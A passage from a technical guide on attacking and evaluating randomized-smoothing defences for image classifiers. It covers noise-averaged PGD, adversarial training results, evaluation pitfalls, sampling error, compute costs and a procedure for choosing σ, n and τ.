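3. Bring δ back within the limit. Under ℓ2, shrink it to length ε if it is longer. Under ℓ∞, cut each entry off at ε or −ε.

PGD with a poorly chosen step size or loss can fail against a model that isn't robust at all. AutoAttack, a standard test since 2020, leaves the tester fewer settings to choose. It runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and an attack without gradients that alters random squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring it closer to being misclassified. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

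This standard version assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. AutoAttack also has a version for randomized defences, which keeps only the two forms of PGD and averages each gradient over 20 noise draws.

### Averaging over the noise

A smoothed classifier's prediction depends on many noisy copies of the input, so the gradient on one copy is a poor guide to changing that prediction. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker draws m noise vectors at every step, computes the gradient on each noisy copy and follows the average. This m is separate from n, the number of noise samples the defender draws.

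Too few draws make the attack weak. Suppose that the gradient on one noisy copy equals the average gradient plus a random error s times as long. In an image with thousands of pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the attack's step and the best direction is then about 1/√(1 + s²/m). A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment, and 0 means a right angle. With s = 10:

| Draws per step (m) | 1 | 20 | 128 | 1,000 |
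|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

With one noise draw per step, nearly all of each step goes in directions that don't help the attack, so it fails on images that a better attack would have broken. Taking more steps helps somewhat, because fresh noise at each step lets the errors partly cancel. Computation grows with both the number of steps and the number of draws, so 20 steps with 128 draws each take 2,560 forward and backward passes per image.

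As in training, it matters whether one averages the losses or the probabilities. Let F(z) be the softmax probability of the correct class on a noisy copy z. The attacker could maximise either of these:

average of the losses: (1/m) Σᵢ −log F(x + δ + ηᵢ)

loss of the average: −log((1/m) Σᵢ F(x + δ + ηᵢ))

Suppose there are two classes and ten noisy copies of an input. One perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.9 on nine copies and one in a million on the tenth. Another leaves it with 0.3 on all ten. Averaging the cross-entropy losses of the copies gives 1.48 for the first perturbation and 1.20 for the second, so an attacker who maximises this average chooses the first, even though nine of the ten copies still vote for the correct class. Averaging the probabilities before computing the loss gives 0.21 for the first and 1.20 for the second, so the attacker chooses the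 second, which fools all ten copies.

The gradients differ in the same way. The gradient of the loss of the average is a weighted average of the single-copy gradients, with weights proportional to F. Copies that are already misclassified get almost no weight, so the attack concentrates on those still classified correctly.

### Attacking votes through probabilities

Vote counts give an attacker no useful gradient, which is also why they are unsuitable for training. Salman and colleagues therefore chose perturbations that maximised the loss of the averaged softmax probabilities. These perturbations also worked well against the vote.

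They tested the attack in 2019 on the CIFAR-10 networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, using 20 steps and between 1 and 128 noise samples. With one sample, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier without noise. This is probably because the noise-free gradient has no sampling error, even though it is the gradient of a slightly different function. A tester who uses a single noise sample can therefore report higher robust accuracy than one who ignores the noise.

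The attack grew stronger up to 128 draws, but not noticeably beyond that. That number applies to those networks and noise scales, so for another defence the tester can keep doubling m until robust accuracy stops falling.

Salman and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't need the network's gradients. It uses Stein's lemma, which says that the gradient of the average probability equals the average of (η/σ²)F(x + η) over noise draws η. The attacker adds up the noise vectors, giving more weight to those that leave the correct class probable. The sum points in the direction that makes the correct class more probable, so the attacker moves the input the opposite way. The formula works even if F is a vote of 0 or 1. In practice the attack was quite weak, which they suspect is due to high variance.

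By a rough calculation, an attacker who estimates the smoothed classifier's gradient by averaging noise draws needs nearly 10,000 draws for a CIFAR-10 image before the error is as short as the longest possible gradient. If the base classifier gets half of the image's noisy copies right, each draw contributes a vector with a typical length of √(3,072 × 0.5)/σ, or 39/σ. The true gradient is never longer than about 0.4/σ, and averaging m draws divides the error by √m. For a 224×224 colour image, the attacker needs about 470,000 draws.

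### Training against the attack

Salman and colleagues then used the attack to train new networks. For each training image, they computed a perturbation with a few attack steps and between one and eight noise draws, added Gaussian noise to the perturbed image, and trained the network to classify the noisy copies correctly. They used the same noise in every attack step and in the noisy copies, which they expected to stabilise the attack.

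The table compares adversarial training with training on noise alone for CIFAR-10. All the adversarially trained networks used a four-step attack with one noise sample and an ℓ2 limit of 1.0. Each entry is the percentage of images certified at the given radius.

| σ | Training | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | noise | 81 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | adversarial | 72 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
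| 0.25 | noise | 75 | 60 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | adversarial | 66 | 59 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | noise | 65 | 55 | 41 | 23 | 9 |
| 0.5 | adversarial | 56 | 50 | 44 | 34 | 23 |
| 1 | noise | 47 | 39 | 34 | 22 | 14 |
| 1 | adversarial | 45 | 40 | 37 | 30 | 21 |

(The figures for noise training differ by up to two points from those that Cohen and colleagues reported.)

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by nine points at the three smaller noise scales, but by only two at σ = 1. Its gains are largest at the larger radii that each σ can certify.

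The size of the training attack matters as much as σ. At σ = 0.25, training with an attack limit of 0.25 gave 76% clean accuracy and 51% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, which is most of the gain in the table with no loss of clean accuracy. Raising the limit to 2.0 lowered these figures to 53% and 45%.

On ImageNet, the best network for each radius lost about two points of clean accuracy.

| ImageNet | Clean, noise | Clean, adversarial | Certified, noise | Certified, adversarial |
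|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | 67 | 65 | 49 | 56 |
| σ = 0.5, radius 1.0 | 57 | 55 | 37 | 45 |
| σ = 1, radius 2.0 | 44 | 42 | 19 | 28 |

(The paper's detailed results give 43% and 27% for the last two certified figures.) These results make the method look slightly better than it is, because the best network was chosen using the same test images as the final score.

Adversarial training also makes the votes more decisive. For the best CIFAR-10 networks at radius 0.5, the certification procedure abstained on 15.2% of images after noise training and 3.3% after adversarial training.

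On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the adversarially trained networks was higher than the robust accuracy of the noise-trained ones under attack. No future attack can reverse this ranking, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack, while robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound. A stronger attack could reverse a ranking based on two robust accuracies, since both are upper bounds.

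At large radii, these networks remain competitive with newer methods. The best one certifies 29% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.5, whereas the off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier in Sun and colleagues' 2025 comparison certify 11%. On ImageNet at radius 2.0, the figures are 28% and 24%. The newer results are based on a tenth as many noisy copies, which somewhat lowers the percentages near the largest provable radius.

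### Attacks beyond the certified radius

Attacking just outside a certified radius shows how conservative the certificate is. Cohen and colleagues did this on ImageNet with σ = 0.25. For each image that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius R, they looked for an adversarial example within 1.5R and within 2R. They found one for 17% of the images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R.

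A successful attack proves that the image's true robust radius is below the distance searched, so for at least 53% of these images the certified radius was within a factor of two of the true one. The other 47% are undecided because the attack had two weaknesses. It maximised the average of the losses, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is not the right objective for forcing a misclassification. It also took 20 steps of length 0.1, so it could move an image by at most 2.0. With the 100,000 copies and error probability of 0.01 used here, the largest possible R is about 0.98, so for the most stable images the attack could reach 2R only by moving in almost a straight line.

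Testers can also use certificates to catch mistakes. If n is large and an attack within a given ℓ2 radius lowers accuracy clearly below the certified accuracy at that radius, there is an error in the test or the certificate. One possible cause is that the noise and the attack use different pixel scales.

### How σ, n and τ can mislead the tester

A larger σ makes the attacker's gradient estimates noisier. The gradient of the smoothed classifier's class probability has length at most about 0.4/σ, while the gradient on a single noisy copy has no such limit. If doubling σ halves the average gradient but leaves single-copy gradients the same length, the relative error doubles, and the attack needs four times as many draws to bring it back down. In a sweep over σ with a fixed number of draws, robustness can therefore appear to rise with σ only because the attack is getting weaker. The tester should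 increase the number of draws, m, separately at each σ until the result settles. With the small noise that defenders add to existing models, the copies are nearly identical and 20 draws may be enough.

A small n makes the defence's answers vary between runs, which can bias the result in the attacker's favour. Suppose the defence classifies a perturbed image correctly in 95% of its predictions, each using all n noise samples. An attack that checks the label after each of 20 similar steps and stops at the first mistake has a 64% chance of recording a success. This test measures robustness to repeated attempts, even if the tester meant to allow only one.

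The same bias affects a worst-case score over several attacks, such as the nine that Kulkarni and Weng used. If the defence classifies an image correctly 95% of the time under each of nine attacks, it has a 37% chance of misclassifying the image at least once. To avoid this, the tester can save the perturbations, run the defence on each several times with fresh noise, and identify the most damaging attack for each image. A final set of runs with new noise then gives an unbiased score for the selected attacks.

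Salman and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rose with the number of noise samples, n, and they attribute the rise to fewer abstentions. A tester who compares values of n should therefore report abstentions separately from wrong answers.

A very low τ can saturate the softmax and stop the attack, as may have happened with Kulkarni and Weng's defence. With two classes, once one logit exceeds the other by more than about 100τ, the less likely class's probability is too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. At τ = 0.01, a difference of about 1 is enough. A small but nonzero gradient would not in itself stop PGD, which uses only the gradient's direction.

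The remedy is again to search for perturbations at a higher τ than the defender's. Salman and colleagues point out that a lower τ brings the attacker's objective closer to the vote but makes it harder to optimise. They attacked at τ = 1 and left open whether another value would work better, so several values are worth trying.

Attacking the logits directly also avoids saturation. The attacker maximises the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, averaged over the noisy copies. A few copies with very large logits can dominate this average, so the logit attack should supplement the probability attack instead of replacing it. AutoAttack includes a loss that doesn't change when all logits are rescaled, but that loss doesn't help if the defence outputs probabilities that have already saturated.

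Two further checks apply at any setting:

- A transferred attack should not lower accuracy more than a direct one does. The one-draw attack on the networks of 2019 failed this check, as did the direct attacks on Kulkarni and Weng's defence.
- An attack without gradients can show that the gradients are misleading, if it succeeds where PGD fails. Its failure proves much less, because noise also disrupts the search for small improvements.

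### Defences that fail under stronger tests

An evaluation of test-time defences shows why these checks matter. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested a range of defences that optimise something for each input at prediction time. None was significantly more robust than static defences. Some weakened the static model they were meant to protect and also increased its inference computation. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising and recommend ways to test it.

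Adding noise to an existing robust model doesn't involve optimisation, but the result should still be compared with the robust model alone under an equally strong attack. A defence that multiplies the number of forward passes should improve on that model's robust accuracy by more than the uncertainty of the test.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* that attackers have often defeated randomized defences without certificates by averaging over the noise. Their own defence adds random noise inside the network as well as to the input. They tested it with AutoAttack and with a self-adjusting form of PGD that took 20 steps from five random starting points.

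On chest X-rays, the PGD attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lowered this defence's accuracy by only 0.9 points, from 89.5% to 88.6%, compared with 14.4 points for an adversarially trained network. The small loss may reflect real robustness, but a test would give the same result if the noise were making the attacker's gradients unreliable. On CIFAR-100, accuracy also fell more slowly than for other defences as the attack took more steps. Dhar and colleagues attribute this to the changing noise, which disrupts long optimisation. If that is the reason, averaging over more noise draws should restore much of the attack's strength. Measuring robust accuracy at several values of m would settle the question.

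### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of images, so every accuracy figure has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N the number of images. At 50% accuracy, this is 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images and 2.2 on 500. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which is more than four points for 500 images.

Comparing two settings on the same images is more precise than using a separate set for each, because most images are classified correctly under both settings or neither and so don't affect the difference in accuracy. If b images are classified correctly only under the first setting and c only under the second, the difference in accuracy over N images is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/N.

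Suppose that two values of σ give different results on 200 of 10,000 images, with one value correct on 120 of them and the other on the remaining 80. The difference in robust accuracy is 0.4 points. If each value were tested on a separate set of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When both are tested on the same images, the standard error is 0.14 points, and the difference is nearly three times as large. The tester therefore needs to save the result for each image, not just the totals.

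Published comparisons on 500 images are often less precise than this. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) compared a new training method with that of Salman and colleagues on 500 CIFAR-10 images. At σ = 0.25, the new method had a clean accuracy of 76.0% against 74.2%, a difference of nine images. If the two networks disagreed on 50 images, the standard error of that difference would be about seven images. The new method also had higher clean accuracy and a larger average certified radius at all three noise scales on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This consistency is better evidence than any single figure, although the results for different noise scales on each dataset are not independent if they use the same 500 images.

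Repeating the evaluation with new noise shows how much the defence's randomness affects the score, but it doesn't reduce the error from having only N images. If each run also trains a new network, the spread includes differences in training, which can be much larger. Dhar and colleagues used five random seeds and report a robust accuracy of 86.9 ± 2.4% on chest X-rays under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 84.5 ± 2.5% for the strongest earlier defence. If the ranges are standard deviations over the five runs, the 2.4-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5, so it could easily be due to chance. Pairing the runs by seed might give a clearer answer.

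## Choosing the settings within a compute budget

Forward passes take up almost all of the compute in a smoothed prediction, and their number depends on the number of noise samples n. The noise scale σ adds no passes at prediction time, but a new σ can require new training and changes how many noise samples a given radius needs. The temperature τ adds almost no compute once the logits are in memory.

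### What each setting costs

A plain smoothed prediction takes n forward passes, a certificate takes n₀ + n, and the two-pass defence of Kulkarni and Weng takes n + 1. Drawing noise and counting votes take little time by comparison, so ten times as many noisy copies need about ten times the computation. In the ImageNet timings that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, a prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000. A certificate from 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, which is slightly less time per copy.

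Most of the compute for σ is spent once, on training the base classifier. Training one for ImageNet took about 288 GPU-hours in 2019, as much as about 9,400 certificates if each ran on a single GPU. Training therefore uses most of the compute for someone who certifies a few hundred images, while for a busy service most of it goes to classifying the n noisy copies of each input. Adding a denoiser to an existing classifier avoids this training but makes each copy slower to process.

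Choosing σ separately for each input requires extra training. Sun and colleagues' full ImageNet pipeline took about 116 hours, even with one step spread over 128 GPUs.

The noise scale also sets a minimum for n. No image can get a certificate at radius r unless

n ≥ ln α / ln Φ(r/σ)

With α = 0.001, this gives 40 copies when σ equals r and 301 when σ is half of r.

To choose τ, the defender has to keep the logits instead of just the vote counts. For 10,000 noisy copies and 1,000 classes, the logits take 40 megabytes at four bytes per number. On V100 GPUs, the temperature search of Delattre and colleagues added only 0.01 seconds per certificate on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 seconds on ImageNet. The larger increase on ImageNet probably comes from computing each softmax over 1,000 classes instead of ten.

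### Computation and delay

Noisy copies don't depend on one another, so they can be processed in parallel on one or more GPUs. This shortens the delay without reducing the total computation. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports 27.09 seconds per ImageNet image for standard smoothing on four V100s, in batches of 2,000 copies. That is 108 GPU-seconds, close to the 2019 figure of 110 seconds, although the match is partly coincidental because the hardware differs. The paper's own method, which learns the shape of the noise, took only slightly longer, at 27.43 seconds, because its extra network runs once per image.

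The table compares timings that Lin and colleagues published in April 2026 with earlier ones from Cohen and colleagues. All are for standard certificates with 100,000 copies.

| Dataset and network | Year | Hardware | Seconds | Milliseconds per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 2019 | RTX 2080 Ti | 15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 2026 | A100 | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 2026 | Jetson Orin Nano | 91.8 | 0.92 |
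| CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 2026 | Raspberry Pi 4 | 690.9 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2019 | not stated | 110 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 2026 | A100 | 123.5 | 1.2 |

An ImageNet certificate takes about as long as it did seven years earlier because networks have grown as hardware has become faster. Current GPUs should be faster than the A100, which dates from 2020. Small devices can process few noisy copies of an input in parallel, so delay grows with n almost from the first copy. A Raspberry Pi 4 needs about 0.7 seconds to run even a small network on 100 copies.

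Comparing running times across papers can be misleading. Delattre and colleagues took 7.10 seconds to process 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, or 0.07 milliseconds per copy. Sun and colleagues took 14.1 seconds for 10,000 copies, about twenty times as long per copy, even though they used a newer GPU (the RTX 4090) and what appears to be the same kind of denoiser and classifier. Delattre and colleagues may have used several GPUs, since they name the model but not the number. Comparing two methods within one paper is more reliable.

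Delay also depends on whether the passes have to run one after another. Kulkarni and Weng give their defence's inference time as twice that of the base network, compared with 46, 8 and 2 times for the three defences they tested it against. The first two search for a helpful perturbation step by step, so a second GPU would hardly speed them up for a single image. In the two-pass defence, only the masked pass has to wait for an earlier one. With 16 noisy copies it would take 17 passes, but on a GPU with room for all 16 copies the delay could stay close to that of two passes.

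### Other ways to spend the computation

Smoothing should also be compared with using the same computation to run a larger network. Kulkarni and Weng tested two networks that had the same kind of adversarial training (DAJAT). The ResNet-18 had a worst-case robust accuracy of 52.45%, while the larger WideResNet had 57.72% and higher clean accuracy. Adding the two-pass defence to the ResNet-18 gained only 0.9 points. But the WideResNet needs roughly ten times the computation per pass, so the two-pass defence is the better choice when the budget only allows computation to double. With a budget of ten passes or more, the larger network looks better than averaging the small network's outputs over more noisy copies, especially since noise alone gave no gain in their ablation.

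However, a trained version of the larger network must already be available. According to Kulkarni and Weng, training with one strong adversarial method takes 150 to 200 times as long as standard training, which is why people look for defences that need no training.

Networks designed so that their output changes slowly with their input can certify an image in one forward pass, without smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues list one, LipNeXt-2B, that certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, compared with 56.1% for smoothing a ResNet-50 with 2,000 passes. Judging by its name, LipNeXt-2B has two billion parameters, about 80 times as many as a ResNet-50, so each pass takes far more compute. The number of forward passes is therefore a fair measure of compute only within one network.

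The proxy certificate gives a weaker average guarantee but needs fewer passes per input. Calibrating it on 500 inputs takes about a million passes, and the savings make up for this after about 510 later inputs.

### A procedure for choosing σ, n and τ

The order matters because a change in σ affects every later choice, while a change in τ affects almost nothing else.

1. Fix the threat and the kind of assurance. Write down the norm, the perturbation limit, the pixel scale, what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets. Decide whether each input needs a certificate, an average guarantee is enough, or accuracy under attack will do. Set the maximum delay and computation per input now, before any results can influence them.
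2. Choose σ on validation images that play no part in the final test. For a certificate at radius r, try values between r/3 and r, each with a base classifier trained or denoised for that σ. For an existing robust model, start around half of the ℓ∞ limit and compare a few values on either side.
3. Choose n. For a certificate, start from the minimum in the formula above and allow for copies that disagree, or use a method that stops once the answer is clear. For prediction alone, increase n until further copies change the results by less than a repeat with fresh noise does.
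4. Choose τ only if the defence averages probabilities or passes a softmax output to a later stage. Compare values on stored logits from the validation images, then use one value for every input.
5. Attack the complete defence at the chosen settings and at their neighbours, with more noise draws per attack step until robust accuracy stops falling. Include the undefended model as a baseline.
6. Measure time on the machine that will run the defence, with realistic traffic. If it is too slow, reduce n first and check the accuracy again. If the required n is still too large, go back to σ.

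Step 2 can use far fewer copies than the final certificates. At 2019 speeds on ImageNet, certifying 500 validation images takes about 15 hours for each σ with 100,000 copies, and about nine minutes with 1,000. But the confidence bound from a small sample penalises small values of σ most, because certifying a given radius r with them requires a nearly unanimous vote. Comparing the raw vote share with the required share, Φ(r/σ), is therefore a fairer way to screen values of σ, and the confidence bound can be left for the final run.

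Certified accuracy needs a small correction too, because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a lower bound that allows for this. If 49% of 500 images get a certificate, the bound is 48% with 99.9% confidence. The bound accounts for wrong certificates but not for sampling error from using only 500 images.

For uncertified defences, measuring robust accuracy takes most of the time. On one RTX 3090, Kulkarni and Weng needed about two minutes to measure clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one combination of settings, but about six hours to measure robust accuracy. At that rate, a full grid of 150 combinations (five noise scales, five sample counts and six temperatures) would take more than five weeks. Varying one setting at a time would take about four days.

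Clean accuracy can rule out some candidate settings. With plain averaging, 16 stored sets of logits per image are enough to compute clean accuracy for every n up to 16 and every τ. Kulkarni and Weng used clean accuracy to choose how many neurons to keep, because robustness usually improved when clean accuracy stayed close to the base model's. For σ, clean accuracy can only rule out values that are too large. In their sweep, larger losses in clean accuracy came with larger gains in robustness, so the σ with the best clean accuracy would be the one that improves robustness least.

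### A worked case: CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5

With 2019 networks on CIFAR-10, smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives 43% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 66% clean accuracy. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 gives 42% and 77%. The one-point lead of σ = 0.5 in certified accuracy comes from rounded numbers, so the true lead could be anywhere from almost zero to two points.

The two noise scales need very different numbers of copies. The table shows the share of the n counted copies that must be classified as the leading class for the certified radius to reach 0.5, with α = 0.001.

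| Copies counted (n) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | impossible | 100% |
| 100 | impossible | 95% |
| 301 | 100% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 87.7% |
| 100,000 | 97.9% | 84.5% |

The minimum of 301 copies for σ = 0.25 is enough only if all the copies agree. If one disagrees, the defender needs 402, and if 1% disagree, about 1,200. For σ = 0.5, one disagreement raises the minimum from 40 to 54. The published certified accuracies of 42% and 43% used 100,000 copies, so a defender who stops at the minimum will certify fewer images.

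The usual certificate also uses 100 copies to choose the class. Including them, the minimum is 401 copies for σ = 0.25 and 140 for σ = 0.5, so the ratio falls from 7.5 to 2.9. On the A100, these take about 39 and 14 milliseconds, a difference that few users would notice. At the Raspberry Pi's speed with SqueezeNet, they take 2.8 seconds and 1 second.

If clean accuracy matters at all, σ = 0.25 is usually the better choice. If an attacker perturbs a share a of the inputs, the guaranteed accuracy is (1 − a) times the clean accuracy plus a times the certified accuracy. Moving from σ = 0.25 to σ = 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and raises certified accuracy by one, so it raises the guaranteed accuracy only if a exceeds 11/12, or about 92%.

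A strict limit on noisy copies can rule out σ = 0.25 even when it would otherwise be the better choice. With 200 counted copies, the largest radius it can certify is 0.46, so its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is zero however good the network is. The defender then has to use σ = 0.5, accept a smaller radius or give up certificates for individual inputs.

Using more compute for training strengthens the case for σ = 0.25. Adversarial training, as used by Salman and colleagues, raises its certified accuracy at this radius to 51%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy and no extra computation per prediction. The off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier reach 57% and need no training, but each noisy copy took about 14 times as long on an RTX 4090 as a ResNet-110 copy did on an A100. The adversarially trained network may therefore be the better choice for a defender who certifies many images, despite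 its lower accuracy.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy collapses when noise is added | The base classifier never saw such noise in training, or the noise is on the wrong pixel scale | Check the pixel scale, then train with noise, add a denoiser or lower σ |
| Noise and extra copies change almost no answers | σ is too small to reach a bend in the decision boundary | Try a larger σ, or drop the noise and save the passes |
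| Accuracy falls as n grows | The smoothed classifier is wrong on images that single copies sometimes get right | Repeat with new seeds, then lower σ or retrain |
| Many predictions end in abstention | n is too small for α, or many votes are close | Add copies or train for steadier votes; without a guarantee, return the leading class |
| Certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero at some radius | All copies agree and the radius has reached its limit for that n | Increase n, or σ if the limit is far below the target |
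| Changing τ has no effect on the predicted class | The defence counts votes or averages logits, or the copies agree | Leave τ alone unless a later stage uses the probabilities |
| A good τ fails on another network | The logits have a different scale | Choose τ again on that network's logits |
| Robust accuracy keeps rising with σ | The attack uses too few noise draws at large σ | Increase the draws at each σ until the result settles |
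| A transferred attack beats the direct one | Noisy or vanishing gradients weaken the direct attack | Use more draws and attack at a higher τ |
| Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack is below certified accuracy at the same radius | Abstentions or a small n, mismatched pixel scales, or an invalid certificate | Count abstentions separately, raise n, then check the scales and the proof's conditions |
| One prediction is slow while the GPU is mostly idle | The copies run one at a time | Run them in batches |
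| Delay is short in tests but long in heavy traffic | Total computation exceeds capacity | Reduce n, stop early on clear cases or add hardware |
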